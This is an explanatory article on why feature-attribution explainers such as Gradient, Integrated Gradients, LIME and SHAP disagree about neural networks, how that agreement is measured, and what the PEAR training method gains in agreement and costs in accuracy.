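# Trade-offs between predictive accuracy and explanation agreement in neural networks

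## Why explainers disagree about the same network

Different methods for explaining a neural network's prediction often identify different input features as important. Developers can train or choose a network so that the methods agree more, but the network may then predict less accurately. Since 2023, a few experiments have measured this loss of accuracy.

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and bank balance, and outputs one score per class, such as "will repay" and "will default". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are on examples with known answers. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network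 assigns to the correct class. Confident wrong answers add a lot to this loss, while confident right answers add almost nothing. Test accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of correct predictions on examples not used in training. It ignores confidence, so the loss can change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

High test accuracy can hide a model's reliance on irrelevant features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a text classifier (not a neural network) that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied partly on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A feature attribution exposed the problem. This is a list of scores, one per input feature, that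 measure how much each feature influenced the model's output. A method that produces such lists for an already trained model is called an explainer.

### What the explainers compute

Write f(x) for the network's score for the class in question, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the features of the input x. The simplest explainer is Gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to images to highlight the areas that set a class apart. A feature's score is the slope of the output in the direction of that feature, in other words how fast the output moves when the feature changes by a tiny amount:

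Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum and the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i adds to the total. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature with the value zero always scores zero. If black pixels have the value 0, a black ball will never show up in the explanation of an image that contains it.

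The same paper introduced the explainer SmoothGrad to address a different problem, which is that a network's gradients can differ sharply between two images that a person could not tell apart. SmoothGrad adds random noise to each of many copies of the input and averages their gradients.

Slopes also mislead where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input x′, often all zeros. It averages the slopes along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

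IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the full difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference.

DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also compares an input with a reference. It runs both through the network, compares the activation of each internal unit, and propagates the differences to the input features in a single backward pass. Like Integrated Gradients, it can credit a feature whose gradient is zero.

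The other two explainers need no access to the network's internals. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off some features in copies of the input and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method based on game theory. SHAP starts from the model's expected output with no features known, then reveals the features one at a time and assigns each one the resulting change in expected output. That change usually depends on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages it over all possible orderings. The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so practitioners use estimates such as KernelSHAP,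 which fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does.

### One function, several attributions

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ outputs 3 at the input (1, 3). The reference input is (0, 0).

| Explainer | Working | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁ | (3, 1) |
| Gradient × Input | 3 × 1 and 1 × 3 | (3, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | The slopes average 1.5 and 0.5 along the line from (0, 0); multiply by 1 and 3 | (1.5, 1.5) |
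| SHAP | Whichever feature arrives last adds the whole 3, and each arrives last in half of the orderings | (1.5, 1.5) |

Gradient gives x₁ three times the importance of x₂, and SmoothGrad gives the same result here because the noise averages out. The other three explainers give the two features equal importance, although the Gradient × Input scores add up to 6 for an output of 3. All of these scores are calculated correctly. A small change in x₁ moves the output three times as far as an equal change in x₂, but the rise from 0 to 3 needed both features. The explainers measure different things, so the question of which feature "matters most" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of those things is meant.

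Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues replace the product with the smaller of the two features, min(x₁, x₂), and keep the same input and reference. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. SHAP averages over orderings and gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

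The reference input matters as much as the choice of method. If the reference for the product x₁ · x₂ moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), x₁ no longer differs from its reference value, and both Integrated Gradients and SHAP return (0, 3). Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that differences of this kind cause more disagreement than any difference in the quality of the explainers. They trained networks on simulated data with known effects. With standardised features, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the fast approximations to SHAP all closely tracked how a feature's true effect varied between examples. Gradient and SmoothGrad did not, but they were very good at distinguishing features that mattered from features that did not. This was probably a favourable case for agreement, because every simulated outcome was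 a sum of separate effects, with no products such as x₁ · x₂. Even so, the methods could still rank the features within a single example differently.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a more general account in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They prove that every explainer above except DeepLIFT fits a linear function to the network over some neighbourhood of the input. For Gradient the neighbourhood is vanishingly small, and for SmoothGrad it is a set of noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients uses the points between zero and the input. LIME and KernelSHAP both use copies with features switched off, but weight those copies differently. The linear fit to a curved function changes with the neighbourhood, so the explanations differ. They also prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error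 is at least as large as the distance between the network and the nearest linear function. That distance is zero if the network is itself linear, which is a first hint that the shape of the learned function affects how far explainers can agree.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the reference input, the path from it to the actual input, and what it means for a feature to be absent.

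### How often explainers disagree in practice

The name "disagreement problem" comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. The sample is small and came from mailing lists for people interested in explainable machine learning, so it is weak evidence about data scientists in general.

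Only one in 25 interviewees thought the raw scores of two explainers were comparable. To judge whether two explainers disagreed, interviewees looked at whether they picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign, and whether features of special interest, such as salary and credit score, came in the same relative order. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six agreement metrics, each a formula that scores a pair of attributions.

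They then used four datasets to compare six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict a risk score. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were AG News, a collection of news texts, and ImageNet, a collection of images.

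Krishna and colleagues compared the six explainers on COMPAS by computing the rank correlation for each of the 15 pairs and each defendant. The correlation is 1 when two explainers rank the features in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. For 14 of the 15 pairs, it was negative for several defendants. Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the explainers in one of these groups disagreed with those in the other. The same split appears in the x₁ · x₂ example, where Gradient and SmoothGrad score x₁ higher and the other two score both features equally.

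Disagreement was worse on text. Most pairs of explainers gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the eleven most important words. This metric is strict, since a word ranked third by one explainer and fourth by the other counts as a mismatch, but the laxer metrics also showed serious disagreement. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

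On both COMPAS and German Credit, Krishna and colleagues found that explainers disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about logistic regression, a linear model. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so explainers go wrong in different ways. But the networks did not predict better. Their test accuracy was 73% against 75% for logistic regression on COMPAS, and 64% against 65% on German Credit. These results are only weak evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and agreement, because they come from two small datasets and the study was not designed to test it.

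Finally, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of whom had also been interviewed, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%. They mostly gave general reasons, such as that a method had the better theory or the newer paper, or that its output matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to decide, and roughly another third had no clear way of deciding.

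### Changing the explanation or changing the network

One response is to leave the network, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged and take more care over the explanation. Han and colleagues advise users to choose the neighbourhood they care about and then use the explainer that fits the network best over it. Other researchers merge several attributions into a new one. The disagreement remains, however, because two users interested in different neighbourhoods will still get different lists of important features, even if both follow Han and colleagues' advice.

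The alternative is to change the network so that the choice of explainer matters less. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, do this during training with a method called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). It adds a term to the ordinary loss that penalises disagreement between two explainers, and a developer can set the weight of that term. They say that agreement does not in itself make a network more interpretable but can serve as a sanity check. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to change the network, conjecturing that explanations of single predictions can be useful for every input only if the function being explained is already simple.

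Making a network simpler so that explainers agree may reduce its accuracy. A network trained only for accuracy can learn whatever function fits the data best, and explainers may well disagree about that function. A penalty on disagreement limits this freedom. A developer considering such a penalty needs to know how much accuracy they would lose for a given gain in agreement.

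## How agreement between explanations is measured

Developers need to quantify agreement to weigh a gain in it against a loss of accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues use six metrics that Krishna and colleagues based on their interviews with 25 data scientists. Of those interviewed, 21 compared the sets of top features, 19 compared the signs, 18 compared the order of the top features, and 16 compared the relative order of particular features. Two explanations can agree closely by one of these criteria but poorly by another.

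### Six metrics for a pair of explanations

Take two explanations of the same prediction, each with four scores:

E₁ = [0.1, −0.9, 0.3, −0.2]

E₂ = [0.2, −0.5, −0.6, −0.1]

Schwarzschild and colleagues rank features by absolute score, so −0.9 ranks above 0.3. This gives the order x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁ for E₁ and x₃, x₂, x₁, x₄ for E₂.

Four of the metrics use only the k top-ranked features of each explanation. Feature agreement is the overlap between the two lists:

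Feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

With k = 2, both lists contain x₂ and x₃, so the score is 1. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. x₂ and x₃ have swapped places, so the score is 0. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations, which is true of x₂ but not of x₃, so the score is 0.5. Signed rank agreement requires both the same rank and the same sign, so the score is 0.

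The other two metrics have no cut-off. Krishna and colleagues designed them for a set of features that the user picks, but both they and Schwarzschild and colleagues apply them to all features of a table. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If δᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, and d is the number of features, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δᵢ² / (d(d² − 1))

In the example, every feature moves by one rank, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Four features form six pairs, and the explanations differ on two of them (x₂ with x₃, and x₁ with x₄), so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

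The same two explanations score 1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.6 and 0.67. They agree fully for someone who only wants to know which two features mattered most, but not by the standard of one interviewed data scientist, who saw "a clear disagreement" between two explanations of a loan denial because bankruptcy contributed positively in one and negatively in the other. The sign of x₃ flips in the same way here, but only sign agreement and signed rank agreement depend on sign.

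Another weakness of rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement is that they treat all swaps of neighbours alike. Swapping x₁ and x₄, the two least important features, lowers the score as much as swapping x₂ and x₃. This matters more when there are many unimportant features, as in text. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) uses a metric called agreement@k, which scores each word by how many explainers include it in their top k. The metric leaves out words that none of them include, because agreement about irrelevant words would inflate the result.

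### Kendall's τ and Pearson correlation

Pairwise rank agreement is an old statistic on a new scale. Suppose that two explanations order C pairs of features the same way and D pairs in opposite ways, with no ties. Kendall's τ is (C − D)/(C + D), and pairwise rank agreement, P, is C/(C + D). Since D/(C + D) is 1 − P,

τ = P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, and so P = (τ + 1)/2

In the example, τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, and (0.33 + 1)/2 gives back 0.67. This conversion helps in reading older work that reports τ. *Order in the Court* (2021), for example, used τ to compare explainers on language tasks and found that in most cases none of them agreed.

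The identity fails when two features are tied in importance, which happens under Gradient × Input whenever both have the value zero. Krishna and colleagues' formula checks whether the first feature of each pair is more important than the second, and a tie counts as "no". If only one explanation has a tie, the score can therefore depend on the order of the table's columns.

Pearson correlation compares the raw scores instead of the ranks. It equals 1 when one list of scores is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, and it is 0.23 for E₁ and E₂. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a pair of explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83, which is possible because the ranks ignore signs. Another of their pairs has a Pearson correlation of 1 but very different ranks, because the scores are so close together that tiny differences reorder them. The researchers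 use both correlations when they train for agreement.

### Metrics for three or more explainers

With more than two explainers, one can compute a metric for each pair. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, looked for a single number, since they wanted to tune a network's hyperparameters (settings such as layer width that a developer fixes before training) for accuracy and agreement together. They define three metrics. Write E[a, j] for the score that explainer a gives to feature j, and n for the number of explainers:

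Summed maximum difference = Σⱼ max over a, b of |E[a, j] − E[b, j]|

Summed variance = Σⱼ Var(E[1, j], …, E[n, j])

Mean Spearman correlation = the average of ρ(Eₐ, E_b) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of explainers

Explanations agree more when the summed maximum difference and summed variance are lower and the mean correlation is higher. For E₁ and E₂, the summed maximum difference is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.5, and the summed variance is 0.25 (dividing by n). The feature whose sign flips, x₃, accounts for 60% of the difference and 82% of the variance.

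The summed difference and the summed variance depend on the units of the output. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein predict house prices in units of $100,000. If they had used dollars, the summed difference would have been 100,000 times as large for the same network, and the summed variance ten billion times as large. A worse problem for studying a trade-off with accuracy is that a useless network can look almost perfectly consistent. If it outputs nearly the same price for every house, there is almost nothing to attribute, so all its scores are close to zero. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein used the mean Spearman correlation in their experiments, arguing that users often care more about the ranking than about exact scores.

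Comparing raw scores instead of top features can reverse the conclusion about which explainers agree. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained about a hundred networks on each of several tabular datasets and ranked ten pairs of explainers from most to least similar. By Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), Gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair in every network. By overlap of the top features, the same pair had a median rank of tenth on two of the datasets, Dry Bean and Breast Cancer. This is probably because the gradient-based scores were small, so they were close to each other and far from those of LIME and KernelSHAP, regardless of how each explainer ranked the features.

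### What random rankings would score

Whether an agreement of 0.7 is high depends on the score expected from two unrelated rankings. If there are d features in total, each of the k features in one list has a k/d chance of appearing in a random second list, so the expected feature agreement is k/d. The feature at any given rank has a 1/d chance of holding the same rank in the other list, so the expected rank agreement is 1/d for any k. Two random rankings order any pair of features the same way half of the time.

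| Metric | E₁ and E₂, k = 2 | Random rankings | Random rankings, k = 5 and d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | k/d | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 1/d | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | 0.5 | k/(2d) | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 1/(2d) | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The values for the two sign metrics assume that signs are coin tosses, which is rarely true of real attributions.

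The last column matches Krishna and colleagues' main comparison on COMPAS, which used the top five of seven features. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. On news texts they used the top 11 words out of about 44, for which the chance level is roughly 0.25. Gradient and Gradient × Input scored 0.61 on those texts, which is well above chance, but the same score on COMPAS would be close to the minimum.

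Krishna and colleagues also found that rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k rose. Its chance level does not depend on k, so the fall shows that explainers match less often at the lower ranks than at the top. Rank agreement was also lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. Chance explains part of this gap, because random rankings score 1/20 with German Credit's twenty features and 1/7 with COMPAS's seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest the larger number of possible rankings as a reason.

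Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, propose a correction for overlap scores in models of DNA sequences. For a raw score s and a chance level π, the corrected score is

(s − π) / (1 − π)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A feature agreement of 0.8 with k = 5 and d = 7 shrinks to 0.3. Applied to pairwise rank agreement, the formula gives (P − 0.5)/0.5 = 2P − 1, which is Kendall's τ again. Han and Kim warn that people sometimes read agreement scores as if 0.5 were a natural midpoint. They consider two explainers that each pick the top 20 of 512 positions in a DNA sequence, and divide the number of shared positions by the number that appear in either list. The chance level is then only 0.02.

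*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compared explainers on text with a baseline that picks words pseudo-randomly, and let k, the number of words selected, vary with the attribution scores. Under one rule for setting k, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input selected about seven words. This raised the baseline, and their agreement with other explainers did not exceed it. Under a stricter rule that selected fewer words, all the explainers exceeded the baseline.

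Random rankings are probably too easy a baseline for tabular data. If one feature dominates almost every prediction, two explainers will both rank it first, which tells the user little about any particular prediction. Han and Kim met a similar problem when they measured overlap with known DNA patterns. Knowing only where in the sequence the patterns usually lie was enough to score 1.6 to 2 times the uniform chance level.

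### Averaging before or after the comparison

To get one agreement figure for a whole test set, Krishna et al., Schwarzschild et al. and Müller et al. score the agreement on each input and then average the scores. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein instead average each explainer's attributions over the dataset first, which gives one list of average attributions per explainer, and then compare the lists.

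The order matters because attributions have signs. In the following example, two explainers score three features on two inputs, and Spearman's coefficient uses absolute scores.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | −0.5 |
| Input 2 | (−0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | −0.5 |
| Average attributions | (0, 0.3, 0.1) | (0, 0.5, 0.3) | 1 |

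Explainer A ranks x₁ first on both inputs and explainer B ranks it last on both. But x₁ raises the output on one input and lowers it on the other, so its scores cancel when averaged, and the averaged lists agree perfectly. Measuring agreement on each input and then averaging gives −0.5. Averaging the scores first can also make two explainers that agree on every input end up with different averaged rankings, because when large scores nearly cancel, small differences between the explainers decide the final ranking. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent the cancellation but would lose the signs. An earlier version of the toolbox behind the tuning study, published by Sequential Parameter Optimization, takes absolute values only after averaging, which does not prevent the cancellation.

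Cancellation is especially likely in the tuning study. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein standardise the features, so that each has a mean of zero over the training data, and use an all-zero reference input. If a feature affects the predicted price linearly, its attribution is a weight times its value, which averages to about zero however large the weight is. The averages therefore come mostly from curved effects and interactions between features, so the resulting ranking may have little to do with which features matter most for a typical house.

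Averaging first also leaves very little data. With three explainers and eight features, the agreement score is computed from only three rankings of eight items. If two explainers give identical rankings and the third differs only by swapping two neighbouring features, the mean Spearman correlation drops from 1 to 0.984, and no value in between is possible. Three random rankings would give 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a single moderate score is weak evidence of agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead average over test sets of between 2,645 and 9,619 inputs.

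High agreement between explanations averaged over a dataset does not ensure that two explainers would give the same reasons for an individual decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. An overall ranking is still useful for other purposes, such as checking what a network relies on in general.

### When two agreement figures are comparable

Agreement figures from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same metric, explainers, reference input, value of k, treatment of signs and way of aggregating. The number of features should match too, or the figures need a correction for chance.

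Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of explainers as on the choice of network. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, the three explainers in the tuning study, all measure a change from a reference input. If the network is linear and they share an all-zero reference, each returns a feature's weight times its value, so they agree exactly. Gradient returns only the weight, so it can still rank the features differently. Including Gradient therefore tends to lower the average agreement for reasons unrelated to training.

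The choice of reference input can change the signs of feature attributions as well as their sizes. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which, for the same network and input, Integrated Gradients gave most features opposite signs when it used an all-zero reference and when it used a mean reference. They advise checking that both explainers explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing references and approximation errors, before calling a difference a disagreement.

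LIME and KernelSHAP often rely on random samples, so they can give different scores on two runs. With too few samples, this approximation error will look like disagreement between explainers. Müller and colleagues found that some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others for stable explanations, and that the default settings of a popular software library were too low for many of them. Krishna and colleagues avoided the error for KernelSHAP on COMPAS, where seven features have only 128 possible subsets, so the method could evaluate them all.

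The signs of the scores can affect even a rank correlation. The Spearman correlation between E₁ and E₂ is 0.6 when features are ranked by absolute score, but −0.2 when they are ranked by signed score, from most positive to most negative. Schwarzschild and colleagues state that they use absolute values. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein do not say which they use when they define their ranks.

Both studies use California house-price data, but their agreement figures are not comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues sort houses into two classes using seven features and compare six explainers on each test input. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein predict the price from eight features and compare the dataset averages of three explainers. A Spearman correlation of 0.9 would be harder to achieve in the first study than in the second.

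## Training a network so that its explainers agree

PEAR adds agreement between explainers to a network's training loss. Earlier researchers had also used explanations in the loss, but they compared the network's attributions with handwritten scores. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead compare the attributions of two explainers with each other, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should matter.

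### One training step

A network learns from its training data in batches, in this case of 64 examples. Each batch goes through five steps:

1. The network computes its class scores, and the cross-entropy loss compares them with the correct answers.
2. Gradient and Integrated Gradients each produce an attribution for every example, explaining the class that the network predicts.
3. The program computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores, and the Spearman correlation between their rankings by absolute score.
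4. It combines the two correlations with the cross-entropy into a single loss.
5. Backpropagation finds how that loss changes with each weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The full loss for one example is

L = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × [1 − μs − (1 − μ)p]

where s is the Spearman correlation and p the Pearson correlation. The part in square brackets is the consensus loss. λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight, and μ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of it depends on ranks. At λ = 0 the network trains for prediction alone. Schwarzschild and colleagues used μ = 0.75 in most experiments.

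The explanations E₁ = [0.1, −0.9, 0.3, −0.2] and E₂ = [0.2, −0.5, −0.6, −0.1] have s = 0.6 and p = 0.23. With μ = 0.75, their consensus loss is 1 − 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.49. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.67, the cross-entropy is 0.40, and at λ = 0.5 the full loss is about 0.45. Training can reduce the full loss by raising the probability of the correct class or by making the two explanations more alike. At λ = 0.5, reducing either the cross-entropy or the consensus loss by 0.1 lowers the full loss by the same amount, and at λ = 0.75, reducing the consensus loss lowers it three times as much as an equal reduction in cross-entropy.

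### Two errors in the printed formula

The equation in the paper differs from the one above, because it adds the correlations instead of subtracting them:

L = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × [μs + (1 − μ)p]

Minimising this would push both correlations towards −1, which is the opposite of the aim. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, because Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the term as a measure of disagreement, and agreement rose when they trained with it. They may have used the negative of the correlation instead of 1 minus the correlation, but the two train identically because the constant 1 does not depend on the weights.

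The printed formulas for the correlations contain another slip. They subtract the mean from each list in the numerator but divide by the lengths of the original vectors, instead of the lengths of the vectors after the mean is subtracted. Two identical rankings of seven features should have a Spearman correlation of 1. The squared deviations of the ranks 1 to 7 from their mean add up to 28, but the squares of the ranks themselves add up to 140, so the printed formula gives 28/140 = 0.2. The result stays below 0.25 for any number of features. Schwarzschild and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 1.00 for one of their illustrations, so they must have computed the ordinary coefficient at least there.

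Coding the formula as printed gives the ranks about a fifth of their intended weight on a table with seven features. It also lets the network raise a positive Pearson score just by shifting its average attribution towards zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues compute ranks with the software package torchsort. A usage example for torchsort, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, subtracts the mean before dividing.

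### Raw scores, ranks and soft ranks

Agreement is measured by correlation rather than by the difference between two explainers' scores because correlation ignores scale. Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the change in the output, whereas Gradient scores have no such constraint, so the two can differ in scale even when a user would draw the same conclusions from both. Ignoring scale also prevents a network from improving its measured agreement just by shrinking both sets of scores towards zero.

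Schwarzschild and colleagues combine two correlations because some of their six agreement metrics depend on ranks and others on signs. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), however, argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* for using only Pearson correlation to compare explanations of text. In their example, two explainers both attribute a positive review almost entirely to the word "great" but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99. This argument is good for long sentences but weaker for a table of seven features, because a loan officer might ask about any of them.

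Exact ranks are also hard to train on, because a small change in the weights usually leaves them all unchanged and occasionally makes two of them jump. In E₁, for example, x₃ has rank 2 whether its score is 0.30 or 0.31. OTT-JAX's software tutorial *Soft Sorting* explains that any loss based on exact ranks has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives no direction for adjusting the weights. PEAR replaces the exact ranks with "soft" ranks, decimal numbers that change gradually with the scores.

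If the smoothing is strong compared with the gaps between scores, soft ranks become a shifted and rescaled copy of the scores. This happens in the torchsort example, which compares the lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 6, 7, 8, 7). The soft Spearman correlation is 0.832, which is the Pearson correlation of the raw numbers, while the exact Spearman correlation is 0.821. With the smoothing in that example, the same thing happens whenever neighbouring scores in the sorted list are no more than 1 apart, as they are in E₁ and E₂. PEAR ranks absolute scores, so its rank term would then be a Pearson correlation of absolute scores. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not list the smoothing strength among their settings, so it is hard to know how much of their loss concerned ranks.

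### Why Gradient and Integrated Gradients

The loss works for any two explainers in principle, but backpropagation has to differentiate through both. This is straightforward for Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which are computed from the network's derivatives. LIME and KernelSHAP would need many altered copies of each input and a fitted linear model for every example in every batch. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) gives a similar reason for using a gradient-based explainer in its training loss.

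Schwarzschild and colleagues also chose this pair because training the two explainers to agree may make the network more like a linear model. The easiest way to match the slope at the input to the average slope along the line from the reference input may be to keep the slope constant along that line.

This reasoning leaves out the last step of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by each feature's distance from its reference value. For the linear function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), with a reference input of zero, Gradient returns (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients returns (2, 3), so they rank the two features in opposite orders. A linear network can therefore still have a large consensus loss.

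The choice of which output to explain also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues reason in terms of the raw class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), which uses Integrated Gradients to train for fairness, also uses the raw score. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so their gradients almost vanish for confident predictions, which makes attributions unstable during training.

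### Second derivatives and computing cost

Ordinary training needs only the first derivatives of the loss, which measure how it changes with each weight. In PEAR the loss already contains derivatives, because an attribution is made of slopes with respect to the input features. Training therefore requires a second round of differentiation to calculate how those slopes change with the weights. In a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx², the slope is 2wx, which changes by 2x for each unit of w. Standard software can do the second differentiation automatically, but it has to keep the whole calculation of the slopes in memory and then differentiate through it.

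Integrated Gradients accounts for most of the added computation. A program approximates the average slope by computing the slope at several points along the line. With 50 points, a batch of 64 examples requires 3,200 slope calculations for Integrated Gradients and another 64 for Gradient, and the program must differentiate through all of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't report the number of points or the training time. Their networks have only about 21,000 weights, so the slowdown was probably tolerable, but a similar slowdown would be a serious obstacle for a network with billions of weights.

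Some of the second derivatives can be avoided with other explainers. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM, an explainer that multiplies a network's internal feature maps by weights computed from gradients. They penalised heatmaps that fell outside the regions marked by radiologists. They differentiated through the gradient-based weights for a convolutional network, but treated them as constants for three transformers, which removes the second derivatives. The method still worked, and in one transformer the share of the heatmap inside the correct region rose from 0.05 to 0.55. Although they trained each network only once, a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

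PEAR cannot treat gradients as constants during training, as is possible with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's feature maps depend on the network's weights, so training can still change the heatmap when the gradients are fixed. Gradient explanations consist only of derivatives, and Integrated Gradients multiplies derivatives only by distances between inputs, which training cannot change. Holding the derivatives constant would therefore leave the consensus loss with no effect on the network.

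### How much agreement rose

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested PEAR on three public tables, each with two classes of roughly equal size:

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 6 | 7,933 | 2,645 |
| California Housing | 7 | 15,475 | 5,159 |
| Electricity | 7 | 28,855 | 9,619 |

Every network had three hidden layers of 100 units. To measure the gain, they compared networks at λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 and averaged the results over several training runs. The figures that they discuss most closely are for pairwise rank agreement on California Housing. Converting them to Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings, makes them easier to judge:

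| Pair of explainers | Agreement, λ = 0 | Agreement, λ = 0.5 | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Integrated Gradients (in the loss) | 87% | 96% | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad and LIME (not in the loss) | 56% | 79% | 0.12 to 0.58 |

Gradient and Integrated Gradients already agreed fairly well before the training, and afterwards they ordered about 20 of the 21 feature pairs the same way. The result for SmoothGrad and LIME is more impressive because their agreement started barely above chance, and the training removed about half of their disagreement even though the loss used neither method.

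But SmoothGrad is only an averaged version of Gradient, so this pair was not entirely new to the network. LIME and SHAP differ more from the trained pair, and their pairwise rank agreement increased with λ on all three datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues report gains on all six metrics and for every pair of explainers, but they call the results modest in some settings. On Electricity, agreement rose while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

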